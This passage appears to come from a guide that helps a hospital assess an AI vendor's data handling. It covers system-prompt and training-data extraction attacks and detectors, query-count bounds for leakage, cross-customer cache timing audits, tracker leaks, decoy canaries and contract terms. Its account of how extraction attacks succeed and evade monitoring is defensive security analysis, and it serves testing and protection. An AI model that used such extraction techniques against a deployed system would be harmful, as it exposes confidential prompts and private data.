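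LeakAgent can also look for training data. On OLMo, an open model, 5.9% of its queries produced text that matched the training data, compared with at most 0.1% for two known handwritten attacks. LeakAgent had to search the training data to calculate its rewards, so a customer can't repeat this on a managed model. LeakAgent's own training is also unstable, and some runs fail depending on the random starting point.

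### Detecting extraction across several requests

An attacker can spread an extraction over many requests that each look harmless. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGuard, a defense that examines how the requests in a session relate to each other. It first scores each request alone and blocks obvious attacks. It then links each remaining request to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough, so repeated rewordings of one question form a growing cluster. Once a cluster has 30 requests and stands out statistically, a second classifier checks whether its pattern of links looks like an attack.

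In October 2026, the researchers reported that AdvGuard detected 91–100% of attack requests mixed into ordinary ones and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the ordinary ones. PromptGuard detected only about 35% of LeakAgent's requests. When LeakAgent and another adaptive attack faced AdvGuard, the share of prompts they recovered exactly fell from 73–95% to at most 1%. The target models were small, and one was GPT-2.

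In these tests, one request in ten came from an attack, a much higher share than a hospital would expect. If staff send 10,000 requests a week and ten belong to an attack, a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 100 false alarms. AdvGuard also blocks the rest of a session once it identifies an attack cluster. A nurse who requests 40 similar letters might produce a suspicious cluster, so the hospital should test such a detector on its own traffic before using it.

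AdvGuard cannot link requests from different accounts, and in short sessions it relies only on the first classifier. This is a serious limitation, because 33 of the 41 models that Zheng and colleagues questioned described their instructions in reply to a single direct question. A detector can also mislead a tester. If the vendor silently blocks the session after the 30th request, later refusals don't show how well the model itself protects the prompt.

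### Bits leaked per query

Suppose the hospital's prompt contains a four-digit door code. An attacker who learns only whether each guess is right needs about 5,000 guesses on average. If the model also reveals whether the code is higher or lower, the attacker can halve the possibilities with each guess and needs at most 14.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, generalize this idea. They measure how much the visible reply Z reveals about the attacker's target T by their mutual information, I(Z;T). One bit is enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. If the attacker accepts a failure probability of ε, the number of queries N must satisfy

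N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T).

When replies carry almost no signal, Kaneko and Baldwin estimate that an attacker needs roughly 1/ε queries. This is a rule of thumb, since the formula gives no finite number when I, the leakage per reply, is zero. For ε = 0.1%, the estimate is about 1,000 queries, compared with a minimum of about 100 if each reply leaks 0.1 bits. For ε = one in a million, the estimate for almost no signal rises to a million queries, while the minimum at 0.1 bits per reply only doubles to about 200. An attacker who wants to be nearly certain of success therefore needs far fewer queries if replies leak even a weak signal.

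In tests of attacks on hidden prompts, safety rules and deliberately erased knowledge, the attacks that adapted to the model's replies followed the formula closely. They typically needed about a thousand queries with text alone, about a hundred with log-probabilities and a few dozen when the model's reasoning was visible. Attacks that did not adapt needed far more queries.

Using the formula to set a query limit could give a vendor false reassurance. The researchers estimate a lower bound on I, so if the true leakage is higher, an attacker needs fewer queries than calculated. They also counted a prompt as recovered at a ROUGE-L score of 80, which the calendar prompt would pass even with its meaning reversed. A limit of a thousand queries is also unsafe for customers with text-only access, since most of the commercial apps leaked in response to ready-made requests.

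### Keeping secrets out of the prompt

A recovered prompt reveals little about how the vendor handles data. It may mention web search or a memory feature, from which the hospital can learn where some of the text in replies could come from. But an instruction such as "never store patient information" is addressed only to the model, which doesn't control the vendor's logs. It doesn't show how long the vendor keeps requests, who can read them or whether they become training data.

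OWASP, a software security nonprofit, advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It tells them to keep credentials and database connection details out of the prompt. Testing cannot replace this precaution, because a prompt that has not leaked in 3,000 requests may leak on the next one, or may be exposed through a shared cache without appearing in a reply.

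The hospital should write its prompt assuming that any user may read it. If the application needs a key for the patient database, the key belongs in the software that queries the database, where it never enters the model's input. That software should also check whether the nurse is allowed to open a record before passing any of it to the model. An instruction such as "only discuss patients on the user's own ward" is not enough, because the other patients' data would already be in the model's input and an attacker might get the model to ignore the rule.

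## Leaks in the service around the model

A discharge letter can leak even if the model never outputs any of it. To reach the model, the letter passes through a web page or the hospital's own software, the internet, sometimes an intermediary company, and the vendor's servers, which may keep a copy. Adversarial prompts miss most leaks along this route, but a customer can detect some of them with other tests.

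### Prompt caches

A model has to process the whole prompt before it writes its first token. A prompt cache stores the results, and the service reuses them when a later prompt begins with the same text, which makes it faster and cheaper to run. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) notes that OpenAI charged 90% less for cached input on its GPT-5 models and that Google matched the discount on Gemini 2.5 and 3.0.

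The speed can leak information if different customers share a cache. Someone at another organization could guess how a prompt begins, send the guess, and conclude from a fast response that somebody had recently sent the same text. The hospital has some protection because a match must start at the first token, and its system prompt comes before the patient's data. A stranger would need the system prompt to test a guess about a patient. This protection is unreliable because system prompts often leak.

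Ordinary leak prompts can't detect a shared cache, because the model's reply is the same with or without one. The tester has to measure response times instead. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, designed an audit that works as follows:

1. The auditor opens two accounts, A and B, at different organizations. Both belong to the auditor, so the audit doesn't involve any real customer's text.
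2. Account A sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces. It may send the prompt several times, in case the vendor has several servers with separate caches.
3. Account B sends a prompt that starts with the same 4,750 letters but ends differently. The auditor limits the reply to one token and records how long it takes to arrive.
4. Account B also sends an entirely new random prompt of the same length, and the auditor records that time too.
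5. The auditor collects 250 times of each kind in random order, so that a busy period on the servers affects both kinds alike.
6. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks whether the responses to the shared beginnings were faster.

The letters are random so that no other customer's prompt could match them. The chance that two such prompts share even their first 15 letters is below 10⁻²⁵.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two sets of measurements without assuming anything about their shape. For each time t, let F_shared(t) be the share of responses to shared beginnings that arrived by then, and F_new(t) the same share for new prompts. The test looks for the largest gap:

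D = max over t of [F_shared(t) − F_new(t)].

Suppose 70% of the responses to shared beginnings arrive within 0.4 seconds, compared with 30% of the responses to new prompts, and the gap is never larger than this. Then D is 0.4. With n times of one kind and m of the other, the chance of a gap at least this large when there is no real difference is approximately

p ≈ e^(−2D² · nm/(n + m)).

With 250 timings of each kind, this gives a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Gu and colleagues reported caching only if p was below 10⁻⁸, which requires a gap of about 27 percentage points.

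A positive result is very reliable. If account A's prompts have no effect on account B's response times, both sets of times come from the same distribution. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 1 in 100 million per audit, however noisy the times are. Ordinary membership inference has no such guarantee.

A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because account B's requests may reach a server that never processed account A's prompt, or network delay may hide the difference. Gu and colleagues list DeepSeek among the vendors that had announced prompt caching, yet their audit detected none there. The strict threshold also makes small differences easy to miss. A hospital that tests only one vendor could accept a false-positive rate of 1%, where a gap of about 14 points is enough for a positive result.

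### What the first audit found

Gu and colleagues audited 17 vendors in September and October 2024. They detected caching at eight and caches shared across customers at seven: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. Anthropic, the eighth, shared its cache only within each customer organization.

Results could differ between two models from the same vendor. OpenAI kept GPT-4o mini's cache within each organization but shared the cache of an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for search. A hospital that uses both kinds of model should therefore audit both. (The timings also revealed something about OpenAI itself. Reusing a shared beginning is possible only if each token depends solely on earlier ones, so the audit gave away an unpublished detail of the embedding model's design.)

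The researchers reported their findings to the vendors in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five vendors made changes, such as ending sharing across organizations or correcting their documentation. A customer therefore can't use the 2024 list to judge a vendor today.

### Sharing through a gateway

Separate caches protect a customer only if the vendor can tell its customers apart. Some organizations reach models through a gateway such as OpenRouter, which offers many vendors' models through one interface. By default, OpenRouter logs in to each vendor with its own credentials, so all of OpenRouter's users look like one organization to the vendor.

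Fahey tested how this affects caches between 12 November and 8 December 2025. The study covered one model each from Groq, Fireworks and OpenAI, and compared direct access with two ways of using OpenRouter. It used 250 pairs of timings for each set-up, with the same test and threshold as Gu and colleagues. Fahey also checked a field in which some vendors report how many input tokens came from the cache.

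| Vendor | Two direct accounts | Two accounts through OpenRouter | Through OpenRouter with customers' own vendor keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing detected | 100% cache hits reported | No sharing detected |
| Fireworks | No sharing detected | Faster responses (p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁵) | No sharing detected |
| OpenAI | No sharing detected | 4.8% cache hits reported | No sharing detected |

The 4.8% figure for OpenAI is far below the study's own threshold of cache hits in more than half of requests. But the two accounts' prompts shared 3,891 random letters that no other user would have sent, so even a few hits mean that text from one account affected the processing of another's.

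The paper reports some of its p-values inconsistently. For direct access from different accounts, its text gives a range of 0.13 to 0.69, but its table lists 0.0083 for Groq, and the 0.13 in the table is from a test of OpenAI within a single account. The finding probably stands, because 0.0083 is still far above the threshold of 10⁻⁸ and Groq reported no cached tokens in its test.

That OpenAI test was a positive control, and it failed. OpenAI reported that it was caching prompts within the account, but the timings didn't show it. The lack of a timing signal between two OpenAI accounts is therefore almost no evidence that their caches are separate, and the case for separation depends on the reported token counts. At Groq, cached responses within one account were slower on average than uncached ones. An auditor should always test within one account first and use the vendor's token counts where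 they exist.

Sharing stopped when customers gave OpenRouter their own vendor keys, because the vendor could then tell the customers apart. Fahey first told OpenRouter about the findings in November 2025 and had received no substantive answer when the paper was written. The results are now a year old, so a hospital that uses a gateway should run the audit itself. Auditing one set-up takes about 750 requests and three million input tokens. Auditing a model that reasons before answering would take more, because the wait for the first visible token includes the reasoning and varies more.

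### Trackers on chat pages

When staff use a model through a website, the page may contain scripts from advertising and analytics companies. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined 42 chat platforms between 6 and 20 May 2026. Twenty-one sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent users' prompts word for word.

The researchers created accounts, asked each general-purpose chatbot about the weather and then about dentists, and switched between the two conversations. They asked the health, legal and education chatbots more sensitive questions. Meanwhile, they recorded everything the browser sent and searched it for the prompts and titles.

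Most of the leaks came from ordinary tracking scripts, which read the title of any page they run on. On a shop's site, that title might be "Men's Running Shoes". A chat platform gives each conversation its own page with a title that summarizes the user's question, so the same script picks up what the user asked. Other platforms exposed more than the title. You.com put the prompt in the page's address, and its pages sent Google an average of 92 requests containing the prompt each time a user submitted one. Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets site owners replay a visitor's session, read the text on the page.

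Trackers could often link the conversation to a person. Thirteen of the 25 general-purpose platforms leaked titles or prompts, and at eight of these, a single company received both the conversation and the user's email address. One prompt that reached a tracker in full described anxiety and trouble sleeping.

A short test can miss these leaks. In a second experiment on nine platforms, six leaked something as soon as the user submitted a prompt, but all nine leaked an earlier conversation's title when the user returned to it. The page often had no title yet when the tracker first read it.

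The study covers free web accounts in the United States whose users had accepted tracking, so it doesn't show what happens on a hospital's business account. ChatGPT and Grok were among the 21 platforms, but both had removed the trackers in question before the paper appeared. Customers who use the API never load the vendor's web page, though they can recreate the problem by putting trackers on their own pages.

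Other studies also found that trackers are common, but they differ on details. In April 2026, *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan and Vekaria, 2026) found that 17 of 20 chatbots shared information with third parties, counting identifiers and links as well as text. Its project page lists Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn as sending out the full text of conversations. Bekos and colleagues found only titles leaking from Genspark and ChatOn, and nothing from SeaArt. The platforms may have changed between the two studies, or the different procedures may have triggered different trackers.

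A third project, LeakyLM, reported on trackers at ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity. ndurner, in *LeakyLM*, objects that the project presents its findings too dramatically. For ChatGPT and Claude, the project's evidence shows that links, conversation titles and identifiers reached other companies, but not the text of conversations. The distinction is fair, although a title such as "Side effects of HIV medication" can reveal as much as the conversation.

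The hospital can repeat such a test with its own account. A tester types an invented patient's name into the chat, moves between conversations, and searches the browser's outgoing traffic for the name and the conversation's title. The test can't detect data that the vendor's servers pass on later, because that data never goes through the hospital's browser.

### Encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the text of a reply from anyone watching the network, but it usually doesn't hide when each piece of data was sent or roughly how large it was. Chat services often send a reply a few words at a time, as the model writes it, so an observer sees a long series of sizes and pauses that depend on the words. Software trained on recorded traffic from known conversations can use these patterns to guess the topic of a new one.

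The observer might be an internet provider or someone on the same wireless network, and would learn the topic without reading any of the text. As with membership tests, the rarer the topic, the larger the share of flagged conversations that are false positives. If 1% of the hospital's conversations concern cancer, and the software flags 90% of these and 1% of the other conversations, slightly more than half of the flagged conversations are not about cancer. An observer who could link many conversations to one patient or one doctor would do better.

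Prompts can't reveal this leak, but the hospital can test for it by recording its own traffic. It could hold 1,000 invented conversations, half about cancer and half about broken bones, train a classifier on 500 of them and test it on the rest. If the sizes and pauses carry no information about the topic, the classifier should be right about half the time, and a result above 54% is unlikely to be luck. A result near 50% doesn't rule out a leak, because a better classifier might still detect one. The vendor can reduce the leak by adding random padding to each piece of data or by sending words in larger batches. Software that waits for the complete reply also reveals much less to an observer, provided the vendor sends the reply all at once.

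### Decoys that show who reads a prompt

Several companies may handle a prompt between the hospital and the model, and each can read all of it. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, describes how his team at the security company Dragos looked for unauthorized readers by sending about two million prompts, each with its own decoys, to widely used AI services.

According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the decoys included a unique web link and a fake key to Amazon's cloud, tied to an empty account. When somebody opened a link or tried a key, the researchers could tell which prompt it came from. These decoys can give a result within hours, unlike canaries that test for training, because they detect whoever reads the prompt.

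The researchers found break-ins at at least three companies that host models. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Dragos* that none of the three knew until Dragos told them, and that the earliest break-in dated from mid-July. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), the Chinese version of the first account, adds that the intruders at one company took every request the researchers had sent during several short periods and tried some of the keys within hours. At the other two, the stolen requests included some marked for zero data retention, a setting under which the vendor is not supposed to store prompts or replies after processing them.

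Besides intruders, some providers read the prompts they handled. One marketplace sent each request to the seller with the lowest price, who could read it by turning on logging. Some sellers, apparently individuals working from home connections, tried to log in to the researchers' decoy servers. Systems at a Chinese AI lab extracted links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention.

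A visit to a decoy link is weaker evidence of a leak than a stranger's attempt to use a decoy key or password, which is much harder to explain innocently. Security software may open links automatically to check for malware. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, gave this kind of explanation in November. It said its security monitoring had stored links from some forwarded requests and visited some of those links, and that it had found no other disclosure of prompts or replies. Even so, the system had stored data from requests that were not supposed to be retained.

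OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the gateway removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (entry points to particular models), some of them as a precaution. The findings showed no break-in at OpenRouter. OpenRouter is adapting the decoy method for its own regular checks.

The hospital could put decoys in invented letters too, but would need to send them often. If an intruder copies requests for only two hours, a decoy sent once a day at a random time has about an 8% chance of being copied, while hourly decoys are certain to be. The hospital also detects the intruder only if they try the key. Somebody who steals medical records to sell them may never try it, so unused decoys don't show that nobody read the letters.

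### Stored conversations

Several vendors have lost customer data that they or their suppliers had stored. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) notified customers that prompts from June and July 2026 had leaked. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had collected samples of prompts for software testing, and that an AI coding agent accidentally published a credential that gave access to them. Someone downloaded the samples, which included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

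A customer may not know of the company that loses its data. Fireworks, which hosts models for other businesses, suffered two break-ins in October 2026. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the attackers took billing information, access credentials and datasets. In the second break-in, they entered through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. One affected business was Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. The attackers obtained chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, according to Arghire (2026) in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*. A Notion customer would not have found the weakness by red-teaming the assistant, however thoroughly.

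Data can also leak without a break-in. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that 302.ai, another intermediary, left 17.6 million files in publicly accessible storage. They included more than 144,000 chat logs, some with dates of birth and home addresses. Researchers found the files by examining the storage, and saw no evidence that criminals had downloaded them. Outsiders can detect this kind of mistake only if they find the right storage location.

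Deleting everything promptly would limit such losses, but an intruder on a live server can read requests as they arrive. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that an intruder could have read requests this way on one of the company's servers on 8 November, including those sent in its confidential mode.

Prompts are useful only where the model can retrieve stored text, such as through a memory feature or a search of uploaded files. A tester can store a random code in one account, then ask the model for it from another account. If the model returns the code, the vendor has failed to keep the accounts separate. If it doesn't, the code may still be in a log that the model can't search.

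### Retention, staff access and internal reuse

Some of what a vendor does with customer data has no effect that the customer can measure. The model's reply to a discharge letter looks the same whether the vendor deletes the letter a second later or keeps it for ten years. A user who deletes a conversation in the app can see only that it has gone from their list. The vendor may still have a copy in a backup or a security log, and the model's answers are not reliable evidence of whether it does.

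Retention can also change for reasons unrelated to the hospital. A court may order a vendor to preserve records for a lawsuit, including ones it would normally delete, which is called a legal hold. A hospital that is not involved in the case might not hear of the order, and none of its tests would detect the change.

Staff access is just as hard to detect. In September 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked internal documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to help improve OpenAI's models. Decoy keys would be unlikely to expose these reviewers, who have no reason to try a key they come across at work.

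Vendors may also reuse prompts internally without training a model on them. Together AI, for example, tested new software with samples of customers' prompts, and the customers learned of the samples only after somebody had stolen them. Planted strings can sometimes detect training, but they can't detect this kind of reuse, because an engineer who tests software with a discharge letter leaves no trace of it in any model's replies.

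## Vendor assurances and the customer's own precautions

The hospital relies on its contract and on auditors who have seen the vendor's systems to judge how long the vendor keeps a discharge letter and who reads it. It needs separate evidence that the vendor doesn't train on customers' data, deletes it promptly, isolates each customer's data from the others', and sells a model that memorizes little, because a vendor can do any one of these and fail at the rest. The hospital can also limit the damage from a leak by sending the vendor less data.

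### No training on customer data

The large vendors all promise business customers not to train on their data, but the wording differs. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services," where Customer Content means prompts and replies. Google Cloud promises not to "use Customer Data to train or fine-tune any AI/ML models" unless the customer permits or instructs it. OpenAI "will not use Customer Content to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees.

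OpenAI's wording is the broadest. Together AI tested new software on customers' prompts, which OpenAI's wording would forbid because such testing is a way of improving a service. A promise only not to train models would allow it, although Anthropic's confidentiality clause also limits other uses of customer content to what the contract requires or permits.

A customer can cancel a vendor's promise not to train on its data, sometimes with one setting. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, an administrator who switches on "Development Partner Mode" lets Anthropic train on whatever the organization submits. Feedback is a less obvious exception, because OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to use it. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company keeps data associated with a rating for five years. If a nurse clicks thumbs-down on a poorly drafted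 letter, the letter may go to the vendor with the rating. The hospital should ask whether the letter then counts as feedback or as customer content, and hide the rating buttons until it has an answer. These business terms don't cover a nurse's personal account.

The contract and a dated record of the account's settings show only what the vendor agreed to. The customer can use canaries to test whether the vendor complied, and an auditor could examine how the vendor keeps customers' prompts out of its training data.

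### Limited or zero retention

A vendor's promise to delete data after 30 days usually covers only the ordinary case. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs, which can contain prompts and replies, for up to 30 days. Google's contract limits storage outside the customer's account to what is "reasonably necessary" for producing the reply, but it gives no number of days and makes exceptions for particular features. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* adds an exception for abuse monitoring, which applies to customers on the standard terms but not to those with a Google Cloud Master Agreement.

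| Data | Vendor | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts and replies on the programming interface | Anthropic | Up to 30 days |
| Abuse-monitoring logs | OpenAI | Up to 30 days |
| Uploaded files and fine-tuning data | OpenAI | Until the customer deletes them |
| Conversations flagged as breaking the rules | Anthropic | Up to 2 years |
| Safety scores for flagged conversations | Anthropic | Up to 7 years |
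| Prompts logged for abuse monitoring | Google Cloud | Up to 90 days |
| Queries derived from prompts for Google Search | Google Cloud | Up to 3 days |
| Prompts and replies that use Google Maps | Google Cloud | 30 days |

Some customers can get zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises them that the company "does not retain their prompts or model responses after a request is processed". But OpenAI still keeps images that its software flags as possible child abuse material, and some features, such as file storage, store data even when zero retention is on. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and can keep text to comply with the law or combat misuse. Customers of Google's service have to take specific steps to get zero data retention, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

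Anthropic designates some of its strongest models as "Covered Models", and its terms for these override any zero-retention agreement. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, including Claude Fable 5.2. The company says it retains this data because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that no employee can read the retained text by default, that a small group of approved reviewers can see flagged conversations, and that a log they cannot alter records each access.

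In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this policy with OpenAI's plan to monitor its most advanced models without retaining business customers' data. Anthropic has since announced a similar option. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated monitoring of logs that the customer can keep in its own cloud account. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with zero retention. Under either vendor's scheme, the hospital would hold the logs and have to protect them. Under Anthropic's, it would also pay its cloud provider for the storage.

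US law also requires a hospital to sign a contract called a business associate agreement before a vendor handles its patient data. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)*, the agreement covers the regular programming interface only with zero retention, and Fable 5.2 is normally unavailable with zero retention. To use that model for patient letters, the hospital needs a separate "HIPAA-ready" account with 30-day retention. An ordinary account with standard retention would also give access to the model, but the agreement would not cover the letters.

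Better evidence than any of these terms would be an auditor's check that deletion jobs ran and removed the data, including from backups.

### Separation of customers

Vendors write less about separating customers from one another. OpenAI's agreement provides for "dedicated workspaces and organizational IDs", but affiliates that share an account also share its workspace, so two hospitals in one group would need separate order forms to get separate workspaces. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI and zero data retention* promises that, in a feature that lets users resume a live session, "project-level privacy is enforced for cached data". Google also gives a customer sole access to any Google model the customer has fine-tuned.

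Buying through an intermediary can weaken these promises. If the hospital's data sits in a reseller's part of Google's cloud, the terms between Google and the reseller apply instead of Google's usual data-processing addendum.

OpenAI and Google both warn that different customers may receive similar output. If another hospital received a sentence that resembled one in a discharge letter, the vendor could reasonably attribute it to chance, but not if the output contained a random code planted in the letter. Such codes and the cache audit test two routes by which data could leak between accounts. An outside penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in, could examine others.

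### Low memorization

The standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic do not limit how much training text a model may reproduce. Vendors give most of their assurances about this in their model reports.

Google's prefix and suffix test for Gemini 2.5 covered more than 700,000 training documents and found no personal information in the memorized output. If the sample was random, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 4 in a million on the share of documents that leak personal information in this test. At that rate, a training set of a billion documents could still contain more than 4,000 such documents.

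The test also misses much of what worries a hospital. A name and phone number take up about ten tokens, so a model could reproduce them without completing the 50-token passage around them. The hospital should ask its vendor for leakage figures on the version it rents, broken down by how many times a passage appears in the training data. Those figures should cover near-exact matches, repeated sampling and short personal details.

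Checking such figures independently may break the contract. Google's terms forbid extracting components of its models, including by "using prompts to discover training data", and Google may suspend a customer immediately if it suspects a violation. Google also lets customers run benchmarks themselves but not through a third party, which could rule out a hired tester. OpenAI prohibits bypassing its protective measures and extracting data in ways the service doesn't permit, and Anthropic prohibits reverse engineering. The hospital should therefore get the vendor's written permission before it runs an extraction test, and the permission should name anyone it hires.

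### What auditors examine

OpenAI gives customers a copy of its latest audit reports on written request, at most once a year. The best-known type of audit report is SOC 2, in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The examination always covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

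A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Suppose 400 employees left the vendor during the year, and the auditor checks 25 of them and finds that the vendor closed all 25 people's accounts promptly. This is evidence that the control works, but the 95% upper limit on the share of all 400 whose accounts were not closed promptly is still about 11%.

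The hospital should check which products the report covers, which exceptions the auditor found, and whether the audit included the vendor's suppliers. Auditors can leave out a cloud host and rely on that company's own report. Notion's customers lost chat transcripts through a supplier, so this omission can matter. If the audit period ended in September, the report is no evidence about December. Vendors often cover the gap with a letter containing only their own statement.

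ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 certificates cover a company's management processes. For 27001, an outside body checks that the company assesses its information security risks, chooses controls and reviews them. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI, including how the company assesses impacts and manages data. Certificates normally last three years, with yearly surveillance audits.

None of the three assesses memorization. An auditor can confirm that only authorized engineers can open the training data even if the model reproduces some of that data for anyone who asks. ISO 42001 requires a company to decide how it verifies its AI systems, so the auditor may look at a memorization test if the company runs one, but the standard doesn't require such a test or set a passing score.

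### The EU's training-data summary

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027. The European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025 and can now inspect models and fine their providers.

In the template, providers list the main public datasets they used and state whether they licensed private data, which websites they crawled, and whether they used synthetic data or data from their own users. Large providers list the top 10% of crawled domains by amount of content, and smaller companies can list fewer.

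If the hospital's public website is on the list, the vendor probably has its knee surgery leaflet. If it is absent, the hospital can conclude little, because providers don't have to list most of the domains they crawl. The contractor's server that exposed the 500 letters would almost certainly be too small to be listed. The entry on user data is more helpful. A provider that trains on business customers' prompts would have to disclose the use of user data or publish a false summary, so the entry is somewhat stronger evidence than a marketing page. The summary doesn't include the number of copies of a text or any memorization rate.

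### When a developer calls its model anonymous

In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting that data directly from the model and the likelihood of someone obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. The developer must consider all the means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, rejected the general claim, which a vendor may make, that a model contains no personal data because its weights are only numbers.

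The Board expects the claim to be backed by documents that cover how the developer chose and cleaned the data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, what limits it put on output, and how well the model resisted known attacks, including membership inference and the reproduction of training text. If the documents don't show effective measures, a regulator can conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The Board set no numerical threshold for "insignificant" and left each case to national regulators.

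Most published tests fall well short of this demanding standard. A prefix test with one greedy reply per document covers only one way of obtaining data through queries. A vendor that relies on the Opinion should also be able to show results for repeated sampling and adversarial prompts.

France's regulator, the CNIL, turned the Opinion into practical guidance in July 2025. It expects developers to document their analysis and, in most cases, to attack their own model before calling it anonymous. It also accepts that a system with strong safeguards can fall outside privacy law even if the model inside it is not anonymous, if the developer shows that users are very unlikely to get personal data out. The vendor of a managed model can therefore cite its filters as part of the argument that privacy law does not apply to the system.

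Ireland's regulator, which had asked for the Opinion, used it to review Meta's plan to train on public posts by adult users in the EU. In May 2025 it allowed the plan to proceed after Meta had added safeguards such as removing identifiers from the data and filtering output. It also required a report on how well the safeguards worked, so that checking would continue after training began.

The Opinion also matters directly to the hospital, because the Board expects an organization that deploys someone else's model to make an appropriate check of whether the developer built it lawfully. A vendor's unsupported statement that its model is anonymous would be a poor basis for that check.

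### What the hospital can do itself

Data that the hospital never sends cannot leak from the vendor. The precautions below work whether or not the vendor keeps its promises, but they don't affect text the vendor's model has already memorized from other sources.

| Precaution | Risk it reduces | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Send only what the task needs | Theft, staff access and training on stored prompts | Drafts may omit relevant history |
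| Replace names and numbers before sending | The same, by making letters harder to link to patients | Missed identifiers, and a lookup table to protect |
| Keep keys and passwords out of prompts | Misuse after a system prompt leaks | Some extra software |
| Search connected documents with each user's own permissions | Staff seeing records they may not open | Upkeep of access lists |
| Scan replies before showing them | Another patient's details reaching a user | Delays and false alarms |
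| Fix the model version | Unnoticed changes after a test | An older model, and a forced move when it retires |
| Switch off web search | Patient details in search queries | Less current answers |

Replacing identifiers protects patients only partly. Software might change "Anna Berg" to "Patient 7" and restore the name in the finished letter. If it misses 2% of identifiers and each letter contains ten, about 18% of letters will still contain at least one unreplaced identifier. At a miss rate of 0.1%, the figure is about 1%. A rare diagnosis with an exact admission date may identify a patient even without a name, so the hospital could also send "day 3 after surgery" instead of the date.

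Google's terms exclude project names and other resource fields from customer data, so its promise not to train on customer data doesn't cover a patient's name entered in one of those fields.

The software should search only the connected documents that the current user may open. A tester can check this by putting a random code in a record that nurse A may read and nurse B may not, then asking for it from B's account. Scanning replies catches some cases where this restriction fails. A simple scan blocks any patient number that is not in the nurse's request or in a record she may open, but it would miss a description of the patient that doesn't include the number.

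OpenAI offers dated snapshots of several older models, such as GPT-5.5. The hospital has to weigh keeping a fixed version against moving to a better model, and should plan its next round of tests before OpenAI retires the old version.

Preview features are poorly suited to patient data. OpenAI does not apply the same security measures and audits to beta services that it applies to its other products. Google's data-processing terms don't cover previews unless Google says otherwise, although its promise not to train on customer data still applies.

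### Clauses to negotiate

The hospital first needs to know whether it may use the service for discharge letters. Google's terms prohibit using its generative AI for clinical purposes but allow scheduling and other administrative work. A letter that tells a family doctor which drugs to continue is hard to call administrative, so the hospital would need Google's written agreement. OpenAI requires a signed healthcare addendum before a customer sends it protected health information.

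Audit rights in standard contracts are limited. OpenAI's data-processing addendum (2025) allows one audit a year, at the customer's expense and only as far as privacy law requires. Where the law permits, OpenAI can provide a summary of its audit reports instead. OpenAI promises to report breaches "without undue delay" and gives customers 30 days to object to a new subcontractor, but it may announce the change in a blog post. Anthropic can update its standard terms 30 days after posting the new version. Someone at the hospital has to watch for these notices.

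The hospital should ask for direct notice of new subcontractors, changes to the model or its filters, and court orders to preserve data. Anthropic promises to notify customers, where the law allows, when it must disclose their confidential information. A preservation order may not involve disclosure, so the hospital should ask for a separate clause covering such orders.

Liability is worth negotiating too. Anthropic's standard terms exclude indirect damages and cap other damages at the fees paid in the previous 12 months. If the hospital pays $60,000 a year and 20,000 letters leak, it could recover at most $3 per letter. OpenAI has a similar cap, but it doesn't apply in cases such as gross negligence.

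A single hospital may lack the bargaining power to change any of this. Anthropic designed its customer-held storage with more than 100 customers, including large banks, so hospitals may do better if they negotiate as a group.

### The hospital's file of evidence

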